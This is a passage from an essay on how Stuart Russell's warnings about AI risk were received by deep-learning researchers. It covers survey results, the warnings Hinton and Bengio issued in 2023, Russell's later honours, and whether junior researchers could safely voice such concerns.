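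### Whether it mattered that he was outside deep learning

One reason to doubt Russell's influence is that he made his name with logic, probability and rational decision-making, while the people who drove AI forward after 2011 trained large neural networks. Many of them thought that his kind of AI had lost, and his prediction in 2022 that the field would swing back towards logic and probability did not help his standing with them. An engineer at an AI company could respect his textbook and still think that he did not understand the systems she was building. LeCun's complaint on Facebook that nobody could argue about the safety of a machine without a design for it partly reflects this doubt.

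The surveys only partly support this view. The respondents in 2016 and 2022 had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences where deep learning developed, and they read the argument under Russell's name. By 2022 most of them still called the problem very important, so even if they discounted his opinion, they did not reject it.

The events of 2023 came close to testing the idea that researchers were only waiting to hear the warning from one of their own. Hinton and Bengio, who had as much authority in deep learning as anyone alive, began to warn about loss of control that spring, but agreement did not rise in that autumn's survey. Six months may have been too short to see an effect, and their warnings may have contributed to the higher estimates of December 2024. Or rank-and-file researchers may pay less attention to the views of eminent colleagues than those colleagues, and the people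 who write about them, tend to assume.

Hinton and Bengio made the warning front-page news, as an admission by the people who had built the technology. Russell had not managed that in ten years of trying. The difference was partly because of timing, since anyone could try ChatGPT in 2023, while in 2014 Russell could point only to *Transcendence*, a film starring Johnny Depp.

### What it cost to speak

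Russell's warnings do not seem to have damaged his career. In 2022 IJCAI, which had hosted the panel he organised in Beijing, gave him its Award for Research Excellence, one of the highest honours in the field. In 2025 the Royal Society elected him a fellow and the US National Academy of Engineering elected him a member.

These honours show that the senior scientists who chose him did not think his views disqualified him, but not that they agreed with him. Such awards usually recognise a whole career's research, and Russell had done enough by 2013 to deserve them. Michael Jordan, who calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, won the same IJCAI award in 2016. Russell might have received the fellowship sooner if he had kept quiet, though nothing suggests it.

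Russell had little to lose. When he spoke in Beijing he was 51, a tenured full professor and the author of the standard AI textbook. A doctoral student who said the same thing still had to find a job, and honours given to Russell nine or twelve years later would have been little comfort. It mattered much more to the student that CHAI existed and that some of its graduates found posts at universities and companies.

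Evidence also suggests that the subject remained uncomfortable long after Russell took it up. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which he signed, explained that it was short because "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The organisers had an obvious interest in presenting their statement as brave, but the AI Impacts survey that autumn gives them some support. In it, 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The AAAI panel of 2009 had said much the same about the public's fears. A young researcher who shared those fears could reasonably expect many of her future referees to attribute them to ignorance.
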